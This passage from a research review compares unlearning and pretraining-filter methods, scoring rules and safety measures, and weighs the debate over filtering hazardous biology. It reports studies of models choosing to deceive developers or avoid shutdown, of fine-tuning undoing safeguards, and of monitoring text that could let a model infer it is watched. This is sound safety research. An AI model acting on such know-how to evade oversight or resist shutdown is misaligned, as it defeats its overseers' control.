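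Scaling relative to chance avoids this defect because it doesn't depend on the other entrants. Defenders of combined scores can fairly argue that organisers should set the scale once, using chance and the baseline, and then not change it. Even then, readers need the unscaled results to check how much the winner's lead depends on the scale.

### What unlearning contests rewarded

Unlearning researchers have run contests with the same problem for several years, and the results show how these formulas behave when people compete on them.

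In the 2023 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, 1,121 teams tried to make a model forget some of its training data. The model estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and the teams had to remove the influence of certain people's pictures. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the scoring rule:

final score = F × (retained-data accuracy / retrained model's) × (test accuracy / retrained model's)

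The score multiplies F by two accuracy ratios, one for the retained data and one for the test set. F measures forgetting by how hard it is to tell the unlearned model's outputs from those of a model retrained without the pictures. Each ratio divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's. A method that kept 95% of the accuracy on retained data and 90% on the test set would keep 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of its forgetting score. The organisers set a separate cutoff for speed, discarding any method that took more than about a fifth of the time needed for retraining, however well it forgot.

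Multiplying the scores penalised lost accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues report that the method with the best forgetting score also lost the most to the accuracy terms. But multiplication sets no minimum accuracy, so a method with half its rivals' accuracy on both sets could still win if its forgetting score were more than four times theirs.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests language models with questions about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. Maini, Feng and colleagues rejected the NeurIPS measure of forgetting because it required more than 500 copies of the model. They scored forgetting and utility separately, arguing that unlearning is best evaluated on two axes. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three measures on each of three sets of questions, so that one very low result would noticeably lower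 the score. If eight of the nine were 0.9 and the other 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.81 and the harmonic mean 0.48.

SemEval-2025 Task 4, a contest on removing sensitive text from language models, went back to a single score. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe it as the ordinary mean of three parts:

- a task score, the harmonic mean of 12 measures of forgetting and retention
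- a privacy score, which is high when an outsider can't tell which texts the model trained on
- accuracy on MMLU

The organisers realised that a badly damaged model could do well on the first two parts, so for the 7-billion-parameter model they disqualified any entry with an MMLU accuracy below 37.1%, three-quarters of the original model's accuracy. A team called SHA256 had the highest final score, 0.711, but its model's MMLU accuracy was 27.5%, barely above guessing. The organisers disqualified the team, and AILS-NTUA won with 0.706.

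The next table shows the effect that a harmonic mean of the three parts would have had without the disqualification rule. The last two columns were recalculated from the published scores.

| Team | Task score | Privacy | MMLU | Contest score | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean, MMLU rescaled for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | **0.711** | 0.518 | 0.093 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | **0.646** | **0.478** |
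| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.310 |

The harmonic mean would have given AILS-NTUA the win, but it would still have placed SHA256's model second. A harmonic mean drops sharply when a score is near zero, but a model that guesses on MMLU still gets 0.25. The combined score reflects the failure of SHA256's model only after MMLU is rescaled so that chance accuracy counts as zero. Any filter benchmark that uses a harmonic mean or a product should therefore rescale for chance first.

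In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team suggests that its algorithm overfitted to the contest's private dataset, which was about twice the size of the public one. A formula for combining scores can't make up for weak measurements. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team that came second argues that the contest's privacy score and its measure of overlapping text are not enough to judge whether unlearning has succeeded.

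Later benchmarks mostly kept SemEval's three categories and changed how they combined them. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU using the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Their privacy score measures how closely a model behaves like one that never saw the data. A method called GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting, 0.79 for utility and only 0.003 for privacy, because it forgot so aggressively that its behaviour became abnormal. Its rank depended almost entirely on the rule:

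| Rule | GradDiff's score | GradDiff's rank | SimNPO's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of all three | 0.009 | 8th | 1st |
| Ordinary mean of all three (recalculated) | 0.59 | 2nd | 1st |
| Harmonic mean without privacy | 0.87 | 1st | 6th |

Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different rankings, and they don't settle which scheme is ideal. The harmonic mean has remained in use. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) adopts the same framework on the grounds that a strong score on one axis can't mask a weak score on another. GradDiff's results support that argument, but they also show that leaving out an axis can matter more than the choice of formula.

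### Capability floors

A capability floor, like SemEval's limit on MMLU, admits only models whose capability cost stays under a stated limit and then ranks them by safety. On the Deep Ignorance data, with cloze as the hazard score, the winner depends on the limit:

| Allowed MMLU loss | Filtered models admitted | Winner | Winner's cloze score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | Weak | Weak filter | 26.77% |
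| 1.5 points | Weak, multi/multi | Multi/multi | 25.74% |
| 2.0 points | All four | Strong filter | 24.44% |

A floor can select any model on the frontier, including one in a dent. If organisers set the limit at a frontier model's own capability loss, no safer model can meet it, because one that did would dominate the frontier model, which is impossible by definition. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but outsiders can understand and dispute a rule such as "we will not accept a loss of more than 1.5 points". A floor also answers the objection that a large gain in safety can offset an unacceptable loss of capability, since it excludes any model whose loss exceeds the limit.

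Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, apply a floor more thoroughly than SemEval did. When one method removes more and another retains more, they argue, picking the better one takes a subjective judgement. They avoid it by bringing every method to about the same level of retention before comparing removal. To do this, they blend each unlearned model's weights with the original's:

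blended weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

They use the largest α that still keeps a set share of the original performance on the data to be retained. Gradient ascent, a simple method, had looked excellent at removal before blending, but it had also destroyed knowledge worth keeping. Its removal was less impressive after blending.

Blending a filtered model's weights with its baseline's is unlikely to work for pretraining filters, because the two models come from separate training runs and the average of their weights may not be a working model. Even a working blend would put hazardous knowledge back. Entrants would instead have to adjust the filter's threshold and train again.

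The main weakness of a floor is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether a filter qualifies. Multi/multi lost 1.01 MMLU points, so a limit of 1.0 excludes it by about one question in 14,042. Organisers can reduce the effect of chance by requiring evidence that the true cost is below the limit. With a standard error of about 0.4 points, and ignoring variation between training runs, 95% confidence would require an observed loss at least 0.66 points below the limit. A limit of 1.5 would then admit only the weak filter, and a limit of 2.0 would add multi/multi but not the strong filter.

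Most of the 7-billion-parameter entries at SemEval finished above the MMLU limit, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams tuned their methods to stop just before crossing it. This does no harm if the limit reflects what users can tolerate, but a floor gives no credit for preserving more capability than it requires. At a limit of 1.5 points, for example, multi/multi beats the weak filter by 1.03 cloze points, or about 11 questions, which is well within sampling error. But its MMLU score is 0.91 points lower, a larger difference than sampling error would usually produce.

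A tie rule would fix this. Organisers could treat any model as tied with the safest one if their hazard scores differ by less than the smallest significant difference (about 2.6 points on the cloze test), then choose the tied model that lost the least capability. On these data, the weak filter would win at all three limits.

It is better to compare methods at several floors than at one, because readers can then see whether the ranking depends on the limit. *GRU* (2025) compares unlearning methods at three levels, with models keeping 85%, 90% and 95% of their original utility. A filter benchmark also needs a separate floor for the adjacent domain, because an average can hide a large loss in one domain. For example, the strict filter of Shilov and colleagues would pass any floor on history and culture, despite the damage it did to medicine and chemistry. A floor is useless when the baseline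 model scores close to chance. SemEval's organisers set none for their 1-billion-parameter model because its MMLU accuracy was already near that level.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Weighted sums and floors score one model at a time. Hypervolume scores a whole frontier, which suits a filter tested at several thresholds. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a reference point. With two axes, each model covers a rectangle between its results and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) notes that the measure agrees with Pareto dominance, so a frontier can't score higher than another that dominates it.

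Hypervolume also has the advantage over a weighted sum that stretching one axis doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every area by the same amount. But the choice of reference point can change the ranking a great deal.

One way to see this is to ask how much area each Deep Ignorance model adds to the frontier. Multi/multi adds a small rectangle between its two neighbours:

(26.77 − 25.74) × (43.91 − 43.21) = 0.72

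The strong filter is at the low-capability end of the frontier, where no neighbour limits its rectangle from below. It extends down to the reference value for MMLU:

(25.74 − 24.44) × (43.21 − reference)

| MMLU reference | Area added by the strong filter | Area added by multi/multi |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 4.17 | 0.72 |
| 25 (guessing) | 23.67 | 0.72 |

These areas exclude the dominated multi/single model. Multi/multi contributes more than the strong filter only when the reference is above about 42.7. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which a distant reference point favours extreme solutions and a near one gives more weight to those in between.

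The reference point can also reverse a comparison between methods. Deep Ignorance includes one model whose data was filtered throughout with the blocklist alone, and two whose data was filtered throughout with both the blocklist and the classifier, at different thresholds. The next table gives the area each method covers, with the unfiltered model's cloze score as the reference for hazard.

| MMLU reference | Blocklist alone | Blocklist and classifier |
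|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2.5 | **11.2** |
| 40 | 38.2 | **43.0** |
| 25 (guessing) | **216.7** | 202.0 |

The classifier has the larger area with a near reference because its models kept more of their MMLU score. When the reference is at the guessing level, almost any model keeps most of the available height, so the blocklist's slightly lower hazard score gives it the larger area. The comparison also favours the classifier because it has two trained models and the blocklist has one, and adding a model can enlarge the area but never reduce it.

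Researchers in optimisation usually set the reference slightly beyond the worst values in the frontier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which warns that results can be highly sensitive to this choice, puts it a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each axis, and *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula. For the Deep Ignorance frontier, the MMLU reference would be

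43.21 − (44.92 − 43.21) / 10 = 43.04

Multi/multi would then add more area than the strong filter. But suppose someone submitted a crude filter with a cloze score of 24.3% and an MMLU score of 40%. It would join the frontier, and the reference would drop to about 39.5. The strong filter's contribution would rise from 0.22 to 4.17, although neither the strong filter nor multi/multi had changed.

A filter benchmark should therefore fix the reference point before anyone enters, most naturally at the capability floor. A model below the floor adds no area, so with a floor of 43.42, which is 1.5 points below the unfiltered model, the strong filter would contribute nothing. The area would then measure how much safety a method provides across the range of capability losses that the organisers consider acceptable.

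### Choosing a rule

A capability floor is the best of these rules for a contest that must name a winner. The organisers should set one floor in advance on tests from the adjacent domain and a looser one on general capability. They should then rank the entries that meet both by hazard score, and break ties in favour of the entry that lost less capability. They should also publish the results under stricter and more lenient floors.

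Hypervolume is the better rule for comparing filtering methods across several thresholds if every method has the same number of models and the reference point is fixed. It is a poor guide for choosing a model to release, because an area in squared percentage points means little to a developer, and a method can cover a large area without producing a model with the trade-off the developer needs.

A developer choosing among finished models should start from the frontier and apply its own limit or exchange rate. A weighted sum is reasonable here because the developer both sets the weight and bears the consequences. It is also convenient for automated tuning, where a program must compare many small models without human input, though it will skip any model in a dent in the frontier.

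Harmonic means work best within a single axis, for combining several adjacent-domain tests after rescaling them for chance. A collapse in the immunology score then still shows when every other subject is intact. The loss-per-gain ratio can describe one filter to a general audience if the loss and the gain appear beside it, but it should not be used to rank entries.

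## Which safety measure goes on the other axis

A frontier, a capability floor and a combined score all require measures of both safety and capability. So far, the safety measure has mostly been the share of hazardous questions that a finished model answers correctly. But a tester could also measure how easily further training restores the removed knowledge, how well the model uses hazardous text that a user supplies, or how often it behaves harmfully. These measures can rank the same models differently, so whether a loss of capability seems justified by the gain in safety can depend on which measure is used.

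| Safety measure | Example | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the finished model | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Companies that keep their weights private |
| Knowledge after further training | Amount of training needed to match an unfiltered model | Developers who publish their weights |
| Ability with the information supplied | Accuracy when the prompt includes the relevant paper | Developers of models with search tools |
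| Harmful behaviour | Share of harmful requests the model carries out | Developers of chatbots and agents |

### Medical knowledge before and after retraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give the clearest example of two safety measures that disagree. They wanted to know whether a developer could use the removed text to make the knowledge harder to learn later. In their method, also called DETER, the developer filters the corpus as usual. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction on the most hazardous removed documents, which raises the model's loss on them. These extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

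Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless proxy for the target domain, with biology as the closest field to keep. They trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, on educational web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They compared DETER with three alternatives:

- document filtering alone, which removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens
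- token filtering, which removed individual medical tokens
- RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on target text and which they applied to the document-filtered model

Glarou and Jaggi measured safety in two ways. One was the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, where a higher loss is safer. The other was how much text from medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They measured retained knowledge by the loss on ordinary web text that the filter had kept, on abstracts from biology and other sciences, on philosophy papers, and on the correct answers to MMLU questions.

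The next table gives the results for the models with 521 million parameters. All the losses are changes from the unfiltered model.

| Method | General loss | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Retraining needed (million tokens) | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
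| RMU | +0.04 | +0.14 | +1.01 | **+5.10** | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| DETER | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.70 | +4.79 | **1.58** | **13.5** |

RMU and DETER have the same general loss. If the safety axis is the loss on medical questions, RMU dominates DETER, and the frontier consists of document filtering, token filtering and RMU. If the safety axis is the amount of retraining needed, DETER replaces RMU on the frontier. DETER then dominates RMU, and so does token filtering, which needs slightly more retraining than RMU and has a slightly lower general loss.

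RMU's lead on medical questions is small and could be chance, since the researchers pretrained only one model for each method and size. At the two smaller sizes, DETER was ahead on that measure too. DETER's lead on retraining is much larger, and it grew with model size:

| Parameters | Medical questions, RMU | Medical questions, DETER | Relative retraining, token filtering | Relative retraining, RMU | Relative retraining, DETER |
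|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +3.54 | +3.94 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | +3.61 | +4.19 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | +5.10 | +4.79 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | +4.69 | +4.09 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The largest models had a gentler DETER setting and a stricter token filter than the others, so the last row isn't perfectly comparable with the rest. At that size, general loss was 0.01 above the unfiltered model's with DETER, and 0.06 above it with either RMU or token filtering.

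The two measures differ even more in another experiment. A training program keeps running averages of its past updates, and DETER normally keeps one set for the ordinary steps and another for the reversed ones. When Glarou and Jaggi made the smallest model share a single set, its loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Judged on the finished model alone, the shared version looks far safer. But its medical deficit disappeared almost immediately in retraining, and the amount of retraining it needed was almost unchanged, at 1.62 times the amount for filtering instead of 1.66. Sharing the averages also did far more damage in biology, where the model's loss on papers rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

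DETER's advantage is smaller than the 20-fold figure suggests. At the largest model size, retraining on 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining text, was enough to undo it. The lead also depends on the definition of recovery. On medical questions, token filtering caught up with DETER by the end of the longest retraining runs. Some of what a model relearns from medical papers may be their style and vocabulary, so a benchmark should test recovery with questions as well as text.

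### Retraining the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar reversal between filtering and circuit breaking. Before further training, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice WMDP-Bio than filtering. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also withstood training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers closely related to the hazard, more than ten times as many tokens as the circuit-broken models withstood.

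This changes what a developer gets in return for a loss of capability. Plain circuit breaking lowered MMLU slightly less than the strong filter did, but if the model's weights are published, a user could remove the circuit breaking by accident.

The 300 million tokens in this study are not directly comparable with the 0.10 million that undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a filtered model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one did, while O'Brien and colleagues tracked accuracy on hazardous questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller, and medicine is a much broader subject than biosecurity. A benchmark that measures retraining therefore has to fix the text, the budget and the definition of recovery for every entrant. The test takes little compute, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of what each Deep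 Ignorance model was trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms. They suggest that attackers may find good data harder to obtain than compute, but they leave this for others to test.

### Hazardous facts supplied in the prompt

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of sensitive biology papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied abstract.

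A point on the frontier therefore represents less safety for a model with a search tool. The strong filter's low cloze score reflects what the model can recall from memory. If the user already has the right paper, or the model can find it, much of the safety gain may disappear while the capability cost stays the same. The filter is most useful when the dangerous information is hard to find. A developer can add circuit breaking to cover the other cases, but the strong filter and plain circuit breaking together lowered MMLU far more than the filter did alone.

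The open-book test probably overstates the problem. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. A real project would require finding many papers, judging which are reliable and filling in what they leave out, and a model with no background knowledge might do that badly.

The same reasoning applies to the capability axis. If a filtered model can read a supplied paper on a dangerous virus, it can presumably also read a supplied chapter on immunology, so some of the benign knowledge it lost would matter less. A benchmark that supplies documents for the hazard test should also supply them for the adjacent benign tasks. Otherwise it would measure how access to documents affects safety but not usefulness.

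### Toxicity filters and their side effects

Filtering out toxic text can improve a model on one safety measure and make it worse on another. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text from which they had removed documents above one of five toxicity thresholds. Models trained with stricter filters wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task. A company that wants a polite chatbot would therefore draw a different frontier from the same models than one that wants to moderate comments.

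The stricter filters also reduced general capability. The mildest filter kept 98% of the text and raised the average result on question answering by 0.2%, while the strictest kept 61% and lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data might explain the loss, but it can't fully explain it, because a quality filter in the same study kept only 46% of the text and raised the average by 0.7%.

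Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic text can make a model easier to correct later. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, which made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

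| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | General loss, clean data | General loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
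| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before any treatment, the clean model dominates the model trained on toxic data, as it is better on both axes. After treatment, the model trained on toxic data is less toxic in every row. With weak steering, it has both lower toxicity and lower loss than the clean model with strong steering. The proposed explanation is that training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress toxicity with less effect on everything else.

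The gain from toxic data has limits. Strong steering cut toxicity to 2.63 but raised the general loss by 0.61, which is severe damage. The toxic data improved supervised fine-tuning, a much more common treatment, by less than two points. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, toxicity after steering rose again. Li and colleagues also added toxic text to the clean text instead of replacing some of it, so the models given toxic data were trained on more text in total.

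### Training only on the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested a broader filter for harmful web text, including text about fraud, hacking and violence. They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, and gave each the same chat and safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

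| Pretraining data | Harmful requests carried out | Average on nine capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The filter lowered capability by only 0.1 points, so a report on capability alone would show almost no downside. But the filtered model was also less safe, so the unfiltered model dominates it. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting the riskier text with warnings and context worked better than removing it.

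However, their capability average is a weak test. Even the model trained on raw text scored only 27.4% on MMLU and 18.8% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test. Both scores are close to guessing, so neither could fall much further.

The timing of the safety test matters too. Before any chat training, attempts to draw harmful text from the standard model succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the team's full safety-pretrained model. Just after safety training, both models complied with almost no harmful requests, so a test at that point would have missed the difference, which reappeared after the maths fine-tuning.

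A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), compared models trained only on safe text with models that also received rewritten text and refusals from some point in training. With ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any chat training. They averaged 36.1% on seven capability tests, compared with 37.2% for models that had the extra material from the start, and nearly all of that gap came from one trivia test. The study has no model trained on raw text, so it is stronger evidence for adding good material than against removing bad material.

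### Filtering text about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that a filter aimed at behaviour did help. They asked whether language models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. They started with the recipe and baseline from *Deep Ignorance* and used a blocklist to remove 9.30% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines. They also trained models on extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI system behaved either well or badly in a high-stakes situation.

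The safety test described such situations and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after chat and safety training. The later test included a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The capability average covers seven tests, all run after this training.

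| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before | Misaligned choices after | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% | 48% |
| Unfiltered plus text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% | 45% |
| Filtered plus text about well-behaved AI | 4% | 7% | 47% |
| Unfiltered plus text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 21% | 46% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices at both stages and lowered capability by about one point. The largest drop on any one test was five points, on spelling and characters. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more but lowered capability by up to four points. The pattern also held on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. On these questions, before chat training, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 40% of the time, the filtered model 22%, and the model with good examples 6%.

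After chat training, the model that had read extra text about misbehaving AI did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. This resembles the result with 4chan posts, but the improvement wasn't consistent. When Tice and colleagues added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action 42% of the time after chat training. They trained one model per condition, so differences of a point or two in capability could be chance.

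### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for why filtering worked well in their study and badly for Maini and colleagues. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from ordinary text or a few examples. The model may also need some exposure to harmful text to learn to avoid harmful behavior.

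The strongest support comes from further training on harmless data. Training the Deep Ignorance models on Wikipedia text didn't change their hazard scores. By contrast, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained an image generator on about 8 million images with no known unsafe ones. Fine-tuning it on entirely safe photographs then raised its rate of unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that the filtered ones didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

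Filtering can still reduce a tendency, as the filter on AI discussion and the toxicity filters did. In the image study, removing the 1.2% of training images that a classifier flagged lowered the rate of unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%, with no measurable loss of image quality. Even the strictest filter left a rate of 13.6%, perhaps because the generator could combine harmless elements into something unsafe. The benefit appeared only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe, so a benchmark using only those prompts would have shown no benefit from filtering.

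The DETER results complicate the claim about knowledge, because filtering alone gave little protection against retraining on medical papers even though medicine is full of precise facts. This may be because medical facts are spread across much of the web. If so, a filter's durability depends on how rare the knowledge is as well as how precise it is.

The distinction seems useful for predicting how long a filter's effect will last, but it doesn't justify a general rule that filtering bad behaviour backfires. The clearest reversals appeared in the experiments with 4chan posts and with only the safest web text, in models that had received further treatment after pretraining. A benchmark for behaviour filters should therefore measure safety both before and after giving every model the same chat and safety training.

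Some text carries both kinds of risk. Tice and colleagues point out that a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. The account contains precise technical knowledge, but the danger is in how the model acts on it, so a filter for such text would need a knowledge test and a behaviour test on separate axes.

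## The dispute over whether hazardous biology can be removed cheaply

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering chemical and biological weapons content out of pretraining data and decided it was unsuitable. Removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects on AI capabilities in these domains". Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought making filtering work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science.

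The published experiments look more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues brought a 7-billion-parameter model's hazard score close to what random guessing would give, with little measured loss of capability. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic itself, had reported a successful filter in August 2025.

Wei's post contains no figures, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the experiments behind it, so outsiders can't place its filtered models on a frontier. Wei granted that filtering is appealing because a model without dangerous knowledge can't supply it to someone who steals or jailbreaks the model. But Anthropic preferred Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, because it can update them when a new jailbreak appears. Wei was also open to filtering out material with little benign use, such as papers on how developers keep AI systems under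 control.

Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, replied that the account was useful but left out what a reader would need to judge it. He asked how much adjacent knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, and whether the filter was a simple blocklist or a multi-stage pipeline. He also asked whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with related benign ones or trained on extra safe text afterwards, whether it used textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether it ran all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

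Wei's argument has four premises:

1. The ability to make a weapon rests largely on broad biology and chemistry.
2. Removing only weapons-related text therefore leaves most of that ability in place.
3. Removing enough science to eliminate the ability would destroy much of the model's benign value.
4. A model with search tools can find what it never learned in training.

If all four are true, a filter is either weak or expensive, and tools weaken it further in both cases.

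### Laboratory skills that count on both axes

There is good evidence that dangerous and benign biology share a foundation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the tests the company uses to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some are about pathogens, but others come from LAB-Bench, a set of ordinary biology tasks, and cover reading scientific figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tests.

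A working biologist would want a model that does well on these tasks. If a filter lowered the scores, the biologist could reasonably count the drop as a loss of capability, even though Anthropic could reasonably count it as a gain in safety. This is a harder problem than deciding where to put MMLU's virology questions, because better labels for the questions wouldn't solve it.

Narrow filtering may still work despite a shared foundation. A weapon might require both general laboratory skill and a few specific facts. If lacking either one would stop a project, removing the facts is enough, provided that the model can't work them out and the user can't supply them.

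Models' general and hazardous knowledge can also vary separately to some extent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models. Beam came eighth on a test of molecular biology, 10.8 percentage points behind the leader, Kimi K3, but first on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, one point ahead of Kimi K3. The pathogen test has only 100 questions, so first place means little, but Beam was about as good as Kimi K3 on it despite being clearly weaker in general biology.

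### Narrow and broad filters

The evidence on whether narrow removal works is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering a whole scientific domain can create a durable safeguard, while filtering a niche scientific topic doesn't. They also cite work that found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Both points favour Wei. The 2025 Anthropic experiment could support either side because its effect looks large relative to chance but small in percentage points.

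Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as narrow. Wei might call the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist a broad filter, since it flagged about one document in twelve. But the study's extra-weak filter removed far less text and still achieved more than half of the strong filter's reduction in hazard score. Wei didn't say what share of the text Anthropic's narrow and broad filters removed, which makes the comparison harder.

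Some evidence supports the claim that broader filtering removes more of a model's useful capability. In the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, extending the filter to the neighbouring sciences made the model much worse at them. But the narrower filter was already almost as effective on biology, so there was little reason to extend it, and predicting Wikipedia text is very different from planning a weapon.

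*Deep Ignorance* also doesn't settle how much capability is lost to filtering, because the researchers didn't test specialised subjects such as immunology. No published experiment shows how much benign science a filter would remove if it were strict enough to stop a frontier model from helping with a weapon.

Wei's estimate of the capability loss seems to be partly a forecast. Wei writes that Anthropic could have made more progress with more research, but that this "likely would have required" removing a very broad set of knowledge. If adding benign biology as replacement data recovers most of the lost knowledge, as O'Brien says it did for the *Deep Ignorance* models, an estimate that ignores replacement would overstate the loss from broad filtering. Anthropic may have accounted for this, but Wei doesn't say.

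### Search tools and agents

The premise about tools is the best supported of the four. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Wei expects the problem to grow as models do more of their own research. Wei also reports that Anthropic tried filtering the material a model could reach through tools, but that this did not give enough assurance against misuse.

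In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought the problem was less serious than it looked. They reasoned that anyone with a search tool could use it directly, so a language model would add little. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, the first author, had changed position. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) calls that argument a product of the chatbot era and argues from personal experience that someone who already knows how to code can still gain a great deal from agents that run experiments around the clock. The same would be true of a biologist, or of an attacker who already has the right papers.

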